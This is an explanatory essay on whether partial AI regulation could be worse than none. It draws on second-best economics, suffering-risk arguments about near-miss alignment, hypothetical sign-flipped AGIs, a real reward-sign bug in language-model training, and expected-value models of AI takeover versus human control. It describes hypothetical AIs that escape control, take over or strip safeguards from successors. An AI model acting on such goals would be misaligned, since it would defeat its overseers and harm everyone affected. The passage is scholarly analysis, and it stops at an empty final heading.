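# Could partly successful AI regulation be worse than none?

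## What the argument claims

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and international agreements through which governments try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of it concerns the most capable systems, which many researchers fear could one day escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Disputes over such rules are often about how much safety they provide and how much innovation they prevent, but some writers argue that rules that only partly work could leave the world worse off than no rules at all.

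The argument claims that some intermediate level of AI regulation could be worse than either none or full regulation, even if no regulation is bad and full regulation is good. On a graph of outcomes against strength of regulation, the line would dip in the middle. This conflicts with the natural assumption that safety rises steadily with regulation, so that half a solution is worth roughly half as much as a whole one. Someone who accepts the argument may conclude that governments should stay out, or that they should get across the dip as fast as they can.

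Partial regulation means rules on advanced AI that fall short of their aim in coverage, strictness, target or duration. Such rules are "worse than none" only if they lead to worse outcomes than would occur without them. That baseline includes some safety effort, since companies would still test their own products, courts would still hear lawsuits, and other countries would still pass their own laws.

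### How a rule can be partial

A rule may bind too few people. The result is a selective pause, which stops some developers while governments, large firms or other countries carry on. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn gives a fictional example in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories. After a frightening film, the United States shuts down its AI laboratories and bans all but the smallest clusters of advanced chips. Some researchers move to India and Australia, and China carries on. Within one to four years AI development is back where it was, but it now happens in countries that care less about safety.

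Other rules require too little of the people they cover. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) until someone can prove it safe, and looks at what lighter laws could do in the meantime. One such law would make companies publish their safety tests and would protect employees who report dangers, but it would not forbid anyone to build anything. Dickens still thinks it would be useful, because it would make it easier to notice a warning shot, a limited AI accident or alarming incident that could move governments to act.

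Rules can also have the wrong target. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a safety engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work only on a small fault in its face recognition, because an outdated law makes approval depend on that. The European Union's AI Act is a milder, real example. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI, the duty depends on one definition, and a narrow reading of it could keep regulators from learning about events they need to know about.

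A rule can also end too soon. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for two years but let factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, developers can use two years' worth of idle hardware to make a bigger single jump in capability than they otherwise would have. Writers on AI use the term "overhang" for a stock of unused computing power or methods that allows a sudden jump like this.

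Real rules mix these faults. The American ban in 1a3orn's story is about as strict as a law can be but fails on coverage. "Strength" is therefore a simplification, because a legislature sets several features of a law at once, and the effect of one may depend on the others.

### What "worse" can mean

Dickens and 1a3orn both have extinction risk in mind, the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. This measure is the easiest to state, and much of the policy debate uses it.

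Some writers care more about suffering. An s-risk (suffering risk) is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. The victims need not be human. Much of the concern is about digital minds, because computers could run enormous numbers of them. Digital minds are AI systems or simulated beings that might be able to suffer or fare well.

A broader measure is total value, or how good the future as a whole turns out to be. The main danger is lock-in, in which a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested in a forum comment that some lock-ins would confine humanity to worlds less than a tenth as good as those it could otherwise reach. He would count these as existential catastrophes, a term that covers extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

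The same rule can be better than none by one of these measures and worse by another. For example, an emergency treaty might halve extinction risk by giving a single government permanent control of all advanced computing. The treaty would be a success in terms of extinction risk but might be a disaster in terms of total value, and its effect on suffering would depend on how that government used its power. Anyone who calls a partial rule "worse" therefore has to use one measure throughout, because a case based partly on extinction and partly on suffering may not show that the rule is worse on either.

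### The theory of the second best

The general logic comes from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, economists at the London School of Economics, published in 1956. Gradoz (2025) recounts in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* that the idea came out of a conversation about customs unions, in which Lipsey remarked that other economists kept discovering the same theorem in different forms.

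Gradoz illustrates the theorem with a baking example. Someone wants to bake a chocolate cake for friends but has no chocolate. Following the rest of the recipe exactly would satisfy as many of the original conditions as possible, but it would produce a bad cake. Using a different recipe or buying something from a bakery would be better.

Lancaster's own example was an economy with three industries. In the first, competition holds the price down to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In the second, a monopolist charges more than that and nobody can stop it. The government controls the price only in the third. Lancaster showed that the government should generally set that price above marginal cost, even though it would be best for all three prices to equal marginal cost if that were possible.

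Suppose a unit costs 1 to make in every industry and the monopolist charges 2. If the government prices the product it controls at 1, some buyers switch to it from the monopolist's product, and the economy makes too much of the controlled product relative to the monopolist's. A price of 2 corrects that imbalance but creates another, because some buyers then switch to the competitive industry's product. The best price is therefore between 1 and 2. If people used the controlled product together with the monopolist's, as they use ink with printers, the best price could be below 1.

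So when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may help or hurt. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Second Best* (2003), an introduction for law students, stresses that Lipsey and Lancaster wrote "in general" and did not mean "always". They proved that harm is possible, but whether it occurs in a given case depends on the facts. Lipsey likewise writes in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* that meeting the ideal condition in one market, while another market still violates it, may raise or lower welfare. He calls the theorem a purely negative result, a warning against using ideal rules as a guide to piecemeal policy. He also denies that it means governments should do nothing until they have solved for the whole system, and says that if he had believed that, he would never have given anyone policy advice.

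The legal scholar Gary Lawson (2022) argues in *The Epistemology of Second Best* that it is unclear whether a partial move toward the ideal makes the world better or worse, even when judged by the same criteria that defined the ideal.

A race between two AI developers has the same structure. In an example with invented numbers, a careful developer has a 70% chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. A careless rival has a 30% chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 40% risk. Overall risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%. If a law binds only the careful developer, its system's risk falls to 5%, but the extra work slows it down and its chance of finishing first drops to 30%. Overall risk rises to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40%, or 29.5%. If the law instead bound both developers, and cut their systems' risks to 5% and 20% without changing their original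 chances of finishing first, overall risk would fall to 9.5%.

This dip depends heavily on the careful developer's chance of finishing first. The one-sided law lowers overall risk if that chance stays above 60% and raises it if the chance falls below 60%. A legislature can't use a theorem to determine which case it is in.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem applies to quantities that trade off against each other and are not separable, meaning that the contribution of each to the total depends on the level of the others. In the example, if slowing the careful developer had no effect on who finished first, its safety gain would add to the total, and the one-sided law would be an improvement. Someone who claims that a partial AI rule does net harm therefore has to identify such an interaction and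 give some reason to think it is large.

Lipsey and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng disagree about what a government should do when it can't tell which way the effect runs. Both picture the value curve as a hill, on which a step away from the peak loses more than an equal step towards it gains. Ng considers a government that already follows the ideal rule and does not know which way the peak has moved. He concludes that it should keep the rule, because a step in either direction would lose value on average. Lipsey replies that real governments hardly ever start from the ideal rule, and that from anywhere else the same reasoning favours leaving things as they are. Neither default applies well to AI. Both rely on a hill with no dip in the middle, an assumption that anyone who fears such a dip has already dropped. Governments also usually know something about which way the effect runs. Lipsey does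 not object to taxing heavy polluters, for example.

### Worse than which alternative?

A partial rule can be far worse than a complete one and still much better than nothing. Critics of a bill often list faults that show only that someone could write a better bill. A commentary from LawAI argues that three critics of American state AI bills make this mistake. Its author grants that their criticisms are not exactly wrong, but argues that if such bills fail, the likely result is a worse law or no law. A list of a bill's faults does not establish that partial regulation could be worse than none.

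Supporters can make the reverse mistake of concluding that a weak law was worth passing because it is better than no law. Passing it may have made a strong law less likely.

Legal Theory Lexicon recommends asking which variable is constrained and why, a question that exposes many of these confusions. For example, an opponent of a national AI law might say that it will fail because other countries won't follow, and that only a global treaty would work. But if other countries won't follow, the treaty isn't available either, so the opponent should compare the national law with having no law.

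### Where the worry comes from

The argument as applied to AI has no single founding text. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopedia entry on an internet forum, records some early versions, all about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can. In 2010, McGinnis argued that governments should fund projects to build AGI safely rather than try to regulate its development, partly because of the danger of an arms race between nations. In 2015, Kaushal and Nolan observed that regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt the rules. They also preferred government funding, for projects that met set criteria.

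Another strand came from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, warned of near misses, attempts that fall just short of their goal and, because they came close, do more harm than a wide miss. The forum post *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* extended this worry to governance. It built on the idea of accidental harm, which the EA Forum's *Accidental harm* defines as "harm resulting from unforeseen effects of attempts to do good". The post focuses on safety work that itself raises the risk, and sets aside the trivial complaint that a mediocre project takes money from a good one.

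One of the post's examples is a cleaning robot. Nobody will sell one until it behaves acceptably in a home, so progress on alignment makes it saleable, and the profits can then pay for more powerful AI that may be no better aligned. The post's governance example is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The post also includes the question of which other risks society has met with false security and "safety theatre", measures that look protective but protect no one, and the observation that even successful regulation often lapses. It is a research proposal written in a single two-hour session, so it doesn't answer the questions it raises.

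Partly successful regulation could be worse than none in several ways. Coming close to a goal can add suffering that a complete failure would have avoided, and a rule that prevents extinction might preserve a world worse than an empty one. Emergency controls can become permanent. Safety measures can delay a failure until AI is powerful enough to make it far more destructive, and a weak official standard can displace precautions that developers would have taken anyway. Rules that bind only some developers can let the others take the lead. A weak law may also use up the political will for a strong one, though it may instead build the institutions and support for it. The general case for imperfect regulation is that it still catches some dangers and governments can fix it later, which counts against all of these mechanisms.

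## How coming closer to a goal can add suffering

Brian Tomasik sets out the near-miss argument in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. Human values are a tiny part of the range of values an AGI could have. The standard example of an AGI with values far from human ones is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that turns everything within its reach into paperclips. It would kill everyone, but would have no reason to create creatures that feel. Alignment research moves AGI away from goals like that and towards human ones. According to Tomasik, this also raises the chance of an AGI whose goals are almost right, which might create huge numbers of minds of the kind humans sympathise with and get something about them badly wrong.

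Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, explains why an AGI with almost the right goals could cause more suffering than one whose goals are far off. Most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most AGIs with the wrong goals would not try to cause it. Training that almost succeeds makes suffering an important factor in the system's decisions, and a small error can then lead the system to cause suffering instead of preventing it.

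In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks…?*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked an internet forum whether AI safety work might increase s-risks on balance. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied with the analogy of a dartboard on which the bullseye is worth a lot of points, some other areas carry large penalties, and a dart that misses the board scores nothing. A little practice could lower the score of a player who always misses the board.

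### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik gives two examples. In SignFlip, programmers give an AGI a perfect formula for scoring every possible outcome by human values and tell it to maximize the score. A cosmic ray then changes a plus to a minus in the computer's memory. The AGI now minimizes the score, which by definition means bringing about the worst future it can. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, but people also make sign errors. In 2016 hackers sent John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, a fake Google security warning. When an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, Charles Delavan meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got in. Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

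In SignFlip, the more accurately the formula captures someone's values, the worse the result is by those values. If campaigners had persuaded the programmers that insects matter, the AGI would torment insects too.

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask the AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It creates abnormal brains that live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This scenario would produce far less suffering for a given amount of resources than SignFlip, because the suffering is a side effect. Wider moral concern could still make things worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power needed to simulate one human might simulate 28 cows. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human would have to regard a universe of miserable cows as worse than one of miserable humans.

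Lukas Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes much the same case, which he calls "miserable creatures". He adds another in which the AI cares about minds in the right way but causes unforeseen harm because its basic assumptions or its method of making decisions is faulty.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show how small a chance of SignFlip could matter. It sets the most suffering that anyone could create in the part of the universe we can reach at 1, and assumes that the future will contain 10⁻⁶ of that by default. An AGI that minimises suffering would reduce this to 0, while one with a flipped sign would raise it to 1. If the probability of a flip is p, expected suffering is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. That is more than the default whenever p is above 10⁻⁶, so a two-in-a-million chance of a flip would make the attempt harmful on average.

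The result depends on wanting to minimise something that is already rare. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible also starts from a future with almost none, but loses only those few if the sign is flipped and gains an astronomical number if the attempt succeeds. With the same starting figure of one millionth, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of a flip is above 999,999 in a million. Many people want both less suffering and more happiness. If they value the best and worst futures as equally far from the default, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of a flip is above about 50%.

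Another set of values wouldn't necessarily be safe. If an AGI built to care only about happiness had its goal flipped, it would aim for a future without any happiness, and an empty universe would meet that goal. But the same AGI is a bad choice in MisconfiguredMinds, because it tries to create as many minds as it can. An AGI that cared only about preventing suffering wouldn't create them.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the default future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, a flip would do net harm only if its chance were more than one in a thousand. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, argues that humanity could reduce s-risks as well as increase them, once the risks from alien civilisations are counted. If humans could prevent suffering that aliens would otherwise cause, there would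 be more room for improvement than Tomasik assumes. Tomasik still thinks concern about suffering is probably good, at least among people who can research such questions, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AGI.

### Could it really happen?

One forum commenter doubted that doing, say, 95% of the necessary alignment research would be likely to lead to SignFlip or MisconfiguredMinds, and asked for a more realistic example. The best answer so far is an accident at OpenAI, which DiGiovanni describes as a low-stakes near miss. In work published in 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Usually that would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a term that kept the model close to natural language. The raters had been told to give sexually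 explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of this accident, participants tried to estimate the danger. One gave a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on the opposite of the intended goal would kill everyone before its developers noticed. He thought it would most likely fail to learn anything. After hearing this, another participant lowered an initial estimate of roughly 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000. Tomasik's threshold of one in a million lies between the two estimates, so the result of the calculation depends on which one is used. Neither estimate is based on measurement. The first participant said that he avoided a lower number only because very small probabilities are hard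 to judge, and that nobody should act on a figure like that.

He also allowed that the bug seems possible if developers take an AI that is already very capable and insert a goal that it follows literally, though he doubted that AI would develop that way. OpenAI's model partly fit this description, since it could write fluent English before the faulty training began. The accident therefore shows that a sign can flip in a real project and produce something worse than gibberish, but not that the error would survive in a system too powerful to switch off. There is no comparable real case for MisconfiguredMinds.

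### The hump-shaped curve

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. The risk of a near miss is close to zero with no alignment research, because AGI ends up with goals like making paperclips, and it is zero with perfect research. In between, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, so whether more research makes a near miss more likely depends on which side of the peak humanity is on.

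The curve shows only near-miss risk, and Tomasik warns against reading it as total suffering. A paperclip maximiser might simulate humans and animals in agony if that helped it to plan, and nothing in its goals would stop it. The AGI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid causing the worst kinds of pain. Another near-miss AGI might misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it than a well-aligned one would. Gloor also expects that an uncontrolled AI could cause astronomical suffering as a by-product, through worker programs that can suffer, detailed simulations of evolution, or wars with other AIs. Total suffering could therefore be high at the left end of the graph and might fall all the way across, even though near-miss risk rises before it falls. Tomasik adds that SignFlip and more realistic scenarios like it could be bad enough to dominate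 the comparison even if they are very unlikely, and says he has no firm opinion.

People also disagree about where on the curve humanity would be without any special effort. Byrnes thinks everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, and that the obvious techniques will at least roughly achieve this. In his analogy, the dart will hit the board anyway, and better aim brings it closer to the bullseye. He limits this claim to the kind of AI he considers most likely, and grants that other designs might end up with random goals despite reasonable precautions. MichaelStJules isn't convinced that better aim would help even if the dart is sure to hit the board, because a better-aligned AI might be more interested in sentience and create more beings that could suffer.

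In a later essay, *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks*, Gloor agrees that progress in alignment could turn wide misses into near misses. But he adds that AI companies would try to align their systems even if every researcher with altruistic motives stopped. He finds it hard to tell whether extra alignment work raises or lowers s-risks, and expects it to have a smaller effect than measures aimed directly at them.

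### Separation from hyperexistential risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AGI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AGI's design should be far from any design that would cause such an outcome, so that no single mistake can turn one into the other. An AGI that contains an exact formula for human values breaks this rule, because reversing one sign would make it work against those values. It is also vulnerable to extortion, because the formula shows what the worst possible threat against it would be.

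Yudkowsky explains why a simple decoy would not protect against a flipped sign. Programmers could define the worst possible event as the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AGI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than paperclips. But the AGI would work out that the only reason anyone would produce such paper is that its own formula forbids it, and it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built. A decoy based on something that sometimes happens anyway might survive, but the programmers would have to weight it so that the AGI spent only a little of its effort on preventing it.

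Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the system. An early AGI would do limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If people labelled examples for it, they would label both death and fates worse than death simply as "bad". The system would then have no description of anything worse than death, so reversing its goal would not make it aim for such fates.

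He thinks this is feasible because a fate worse than death requires an AI that picks out particular terrible outcomes, and developers can stay well away from building one. Destruction is harder to rule out, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, and developers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Avoiding a fate worse than death means not trying to teach an early AGI all of human values. MichaelStJules notes that this makes some research on value learning, in which an AI infers what people want, look risky.

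Gloor's 2016 essay proposes a further safeguard, a simpler backup goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. Measures like these could reduce the suffering added at every level of partial success, so that humanity wouldn't have to choose between more alignment research and less.

### From alignment to regulation

This argument can lead to a conclusion about AI laws in two ways. The first is direct. A law that makes companies do more alignment work moves the world along Tomasik's curve, which makes a near miss more likely if the peak is still ahead. But if Byrnes is right that companies will get roughly the AI they intend anyway, the world without regulation may already be near or beyond the peak, and the law would then reduce the risk. A law that only limits the size of AI systems needn't move the world along the curve at all.

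The content of the law matters too. As a precaution, a legislature might order developers to build a complete account of human values into every powerful system, so that it could recognise any harm. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, this would bring those systems closer to the worst outcomes.

The idea can also apply by analogy, with the law itself as the near miss. Tomasik's general definition, which doesn't mention computers, is that one party tries to tell another what it wants, the message changes slightly, and the result is worse than if the first party had said nothing. In one of his examples, Anthony campaigns for compassion towards animals and persuades Briana. She concludes that wild animals suffer so much that there should be fewer of them, and campaigns to reduce their habitat. This horrifies Anthony, who would have been better off if she had taken up something unrelated, such as stamp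 collecting.

His example of mercy releases is closer to regulation. Some Buddhists have long freed captive animals as an act of compassion. This has become a business. Organisations order birds in bulk from retailers, and hunters wait to recapture them as soon as they are freed. The custom rewards the act of release, so traders supply animals to release. Laws can fail in the same way when they regulate something slightly different from what the government cares about. Suppose a government worries that some AI systems can suffer, and forbids companies to delete them but sets no standard for their treatment. A company that would have shut down a distressed system now has to keep it running.

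A more important case is a set of rules that keeps humans in control of AI but protects nobody else. Governments might require human oversight of every powerful system, enforce it well, and prevent extinction and a takeover by AI. Companies could then run enormous numbers of digital minds as workers, with no duty to consider their welfare. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, in which most of the suffering was a by-product that slaveholders allowed because they gave the victims no moral weight. He adds that nobody knows how hard it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all.

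Gloor has a separate category, "controlled AI gone bad", for cases where the builders get exactly the AI they wanted but wanted the wrong thing. One of his examples is an AI that ignores the suffering of minds that are unfamiliar or can't speak for themselves. In another, the AI gives every living person a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and some of the owners turn out to be cruel. Legally, the owners would have very strong property rights and face no law against cruelty.

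In SignFlip, the attempt to specify human values creates the danger. In these cases, rules that protect only humans keep alive a civilisation that may make digital minds suffer through neglect, though the rules don't make anyone want that suffering. An uncontrolled AI might also cause it through neglect, so the rules are worse than none for suffering only if surviving humans would cause more of it than the AI that would have replaced them. Tomasik has estimated whether they would, but that is a separate question from how close the rules came to their goal.

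A law also has no equivalent of a flipped sign. SignFlip requires a precise statement of what is good and a powerful machine that maximizes the reverse without checking whether anyone intended it. If a printer's error removed the word "not" from a statute against cruelty, officials would notice, courts would try to read the statute sensibly, and the legislature would correct it. Tomasik makes a similar point about changes in human values. People have much the same brains and basic instincts, so it is hard to imagine most of them wanting to maximize suffering. He is not wholly reassured by this, because many religious believers have regarded eternal torture as just.

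Companies search hard for the cheapest way to comply with a law, and that search can defeat the law's purpose. But they are trying to save money, so any suffering they cause is a side effect, as in MisconfiguredMinds. This weakens the one-in-a-million calculation for regulation. Suppose that the worst likely result of a flawed law is ten times the default amount of suffering, and that a successful law would remove the default amount entirely. The law then does harm on average only if its chance of failing in that way is above 10%. These figures are invented, but the original result depended heavily on comparing a tiny default with the worst outcome physically possible. Someone who wants to use the near-miss argument against a law has to show that a bad result is fairly likely, not just possible.

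That may still be true of some laws. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that whenever he examined a particular AI project's long-term effects, he found the project nearly as likely to do harm as good. MichaelStJules quotes this as a reason for pessimism about AI safety work in general. Byrnes replies that Muehlhauser was writing about governance. Byrnes would not be surprised if it were unclear far more often there than in technical research whether a project does more good than harm. Muehlhauser's judgement reflects great uncertainty of every kind, and near misses are only one possible source of it.

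Gloor recommends continuing the main work on alignment while adding specific measures against the ways it could backfire. He thinks this is most likely to be right when those measures will be reasonably effective and further study would reveal little about whether alignment work is good or bad overall. In a treaty that keeps humans in control, the equivalent measure would be a clause on the treatment of digital minds, if laws on the status of AI systems leave room for one.

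## When survival is worse than extinction

Rules that prevent extinction can still lead to a bad future. Whether such rules are worse than none depends on how bad the future is compared with the AI takeover they prevented, and on how likely they are to lead to that future.

### The threshold

In this comparison, an empty universe has value zero, a good surviving future has value V, a bad one has value −S, and an AI takeover has value −U. Takeover has a separate value from an empty universe because an uncontrolled AI may cause suffering long after it has killed everyone. A partial rule moves a probability D from takeover to survival. A share q of D goes to the bad surviving future and the rest to the good one.

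Without the rule, this slice of probability adds −D × U to the expected value of the future. With the rule, it adds D × [(1 − q)V − qS]. The effect of the rule is the difference between the two:

change = D × [(1 − q)V − qS + U]

The change is negative when q is greater than (V + U) / (V + S).

Suppose a rule cuts the chance of takeover by ten percentage points (D = 0.1) and a fifth of the futures it saves turn out badly (q = 0.2). A good future is worth 1, and a takeover is worth the same as an empty universe (U = 0). If a bad future is as bad as a good one is good (S = 1), the change in expected value is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.06, and the rule would do harm only if more than half of the saved futures went badly. If a bad future is ten times as bad (S = 10), the change is 0.1 × (0.8 − 2) = −0.12, and the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody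 has measured any of these quantities.

The threshold doesn't depend on D. A more effective rule saves more futures, but if too many of them are bad, it does more harm. If partial regulation is harmful for this reason, stricter regulation helps only if it also lowers q. In the example with S = 10, cutting q from 20% to 5% would turn the loss of 0.12 into a gain of 0.045. The result would be the dip described at the start, where no regulation scores zero, partial regulation scores below zero and fuller regulation scores above it.

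The value of U can also change the answer. With S = 10 and q = 0.2, the break-even point is a takeover 1.2 units worse than an empty universe. If a takeover is at least as bad as the bad surviving future, the threshold is 100% or more, and the rule can't do harm in this way.

The formula leaves out the futures in which humanity would have survived without the rule. A rule can change those too, for instance by creating emergency powers that never lapse. In the example with S = 1, moving three percentage points of probability from good survival to bad survival would subtract 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 and cancel the whole gain.

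### Which futures a rule saves

The futures that a rule saves may be worse than those that would have survived without it. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated, poorly directed or fragile. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) had already raised this problem for a common argument that multiplies a small cut in risk by the immense value of the future. In Nick Bostrom's famous version, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. If the saved futures are worse than average, this calculation overestimates the value of cutting the risk.

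How the rule works probably matters as well. A treaty that many countries negotiated and kept would be evidence that the world can cooperate, so q might be low. If one government instead stopped a takeover at the last moment by seizing every data centre, that would be evidence of the opposite, even though D could be the same in both cases.

Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that an effort to secure a long happy future may make it long but not happy. Any such effort therefore also raises the chance of a long miserable future, even if by a smaller amount. Someone who cares only about the average result can accept that, but a cautious person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might not. In the example with S = 1, giving the bad future more than four times its ordinary weight makes the rule look harmful.

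### Would humans cause more suffering than an uncontrolled AI?

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding says that people discussing proposals to halt AI development tend to divide the possible outcomes into "doom", in which humanity loses control of AI and dies out, and everything else, which they count as good. He thinks this is inaccurate even as a first approximation, because human control also carries a serious risk of the worst outcomes. He cites writing on human moral failings, and argues that competition would probably shape many futures whether or not humans were in charge.

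Vinding thinks it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, even by the standards of people who don't put suffering first. He doesn't argue this in detail, and he isn't against campaigning for a pause, which he thinks a reasonable person could support. His main objection is that other work would probably do more to reduce suffering. He considers preventing horrific futures about equally urgent whether AI or humans would be in control.

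Vinding cites a list of beliefs that Tomasik has published on Reducing Suffering as evidence that the question is open. Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would, in expectation, result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. He gives a 72% probability that human-inspired colonisation of space, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. He warns that most of his numbers are quick guesses.

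The 52% figure can't be used directly in the formula because it concerns which kind of AGI causes more suffering, not how much more. Suppose human control has a 52% chance of reducing suffering and a 48% chance of increasing it. If the possible increase is more than about 8% larger than the possible reduction, human control adds suffering on average.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik also tries to estimate how much suffering would result from a typical uncontrolled AI and from one that carries out human wishes. His figures, which he calls made up, are in arbitrary units, with negative numbers standing for suffering caused.

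| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker programs and other parts of the system that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would probably avoid | −10 | |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Wild animals and simulations of nature | | −3.2 |
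| Unforeseen ways to make the physical universe larger | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Human empathy lowers the figure for experiments, since people might look for painless methods, as some now do with laboratory animals. But people are more likely than a random AI to want enormous numbers of conscious simulations, for example as violent games. Most of these might be harmless, but some scenarios include so many that even a small share of horrific ones would matter.

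The totals are only 9% apart, and they slightly favor the opposite conclusion from the 52%. Lowering the entry for simulations from 100 to 80 would reverse their order. Tomasik says the analysis has huge error bars. The result also depends on the uncontrolled AI's goal. An AI with a goal such as eliminating cancer would prefer a smaller universe to a larger one. Tomasik guesses that this would change one entry from −100 to +50, which would bring the AI's total to −60.

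Pablo Stafforini is more confident than Tomasik, and in *My beliefs, updated* he gave 5% on almost the same question that Tomasik gave 52%. His reason, from an earlier version of the list called *My beliefs*, is that uncontrolled AGI will probably result in no suffering at all. But he also expects the future to contain more happiness than suffering, because the people who shape it will strongly prefer happiness. On his assumptions, a rule that keeps humans in control makes the world worse if only suffering counts, but probably much better if happiness counts as well.

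### Is preventing extinction good on average?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz consider extinction from any cause. They assume that most of the people and animals who will ever live would live after humanity spreads into space, so they mainly ask whether that expansion would be good. If it simply extended the present world across many planets, the answer would be unclear. Their model of such a future comes out positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives more weight to small wild animals, many of which live short and painful lives.

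Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make a more general argument about what future people will want. People with more knowledge and more time to reflect might come to share the values we would hold after careful thought, or to care about unrelated things. They are unlikely to want exactly the opposite of what we would value, because that is only one of a vast number of possible goals. Unrelated goals can still do great harm through side effects, as when people who want cheap meat create factory farms. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think deliberate efforts would matter more than side effects, since a mind designed to be happy would produce far more happiness than a program designed for work would produce by accident. They conclude that expansion into space would be bad only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing harm.

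DiGiovanni replies that such views deserve more weight than they usually get. If enough happiness can always make up for suffering, a perfect world is worse than one with any number of people in agony, as long as that world also has a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living. He finds it more plausible that nothing can compensate for the most intense suffering. For people who don't accept this, he adds that many believe a good future needs several things at once, such as knowledge, freedom and friendship as well as pleasure. Pain alone is enough to make a world very bad, so most futures might lack much of what is good while containing plenty of what is bad.

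DiGiovanni is also less hopeful about moral progress. Someone who predicted in 1921 that growing compassion would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming came afterwards. Digital minds are even stranger to people than chickens are, so compassion could fail to prevent their suffering too.

Pilz, Bergman and colleagues likewise describe reasons why reducing extinction risk could be harmful in expectation.

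The two sides also disagree about what would happen without humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that someone else might colonise space instead, probably with values further from ours. DiGiovanni turns this into a condition for people who think human expansion would be bad. If others would take humanity's place with probability p, and their expansion would be x times as bad as ours, then preventing extinction helps only if x is greater than 1/p. If the probability is one in two, their expansion would have to be more than twice as bad as ours.

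For extinction caused by AI, p is close to 1, because the AI that killed everyone would probably spread into space itself. Prevention is then worthwhile even if the AI's future would be only slightly worse than the human one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it would be worse, because an AI with unrelated goals wouldn't care whether its digital workers suffered. They conclude that preventing extinction by AI is probably good even for someone who gives overriding priority to reducing suffering and is sceptical about preventing extinction in general. DiGiovanni, referring to an analysis by Tomasik, finds it plausible that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would, but he says this is very tentative. Neither side has much evidence on U, which decides the matter for AI.

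### Survival with little of value

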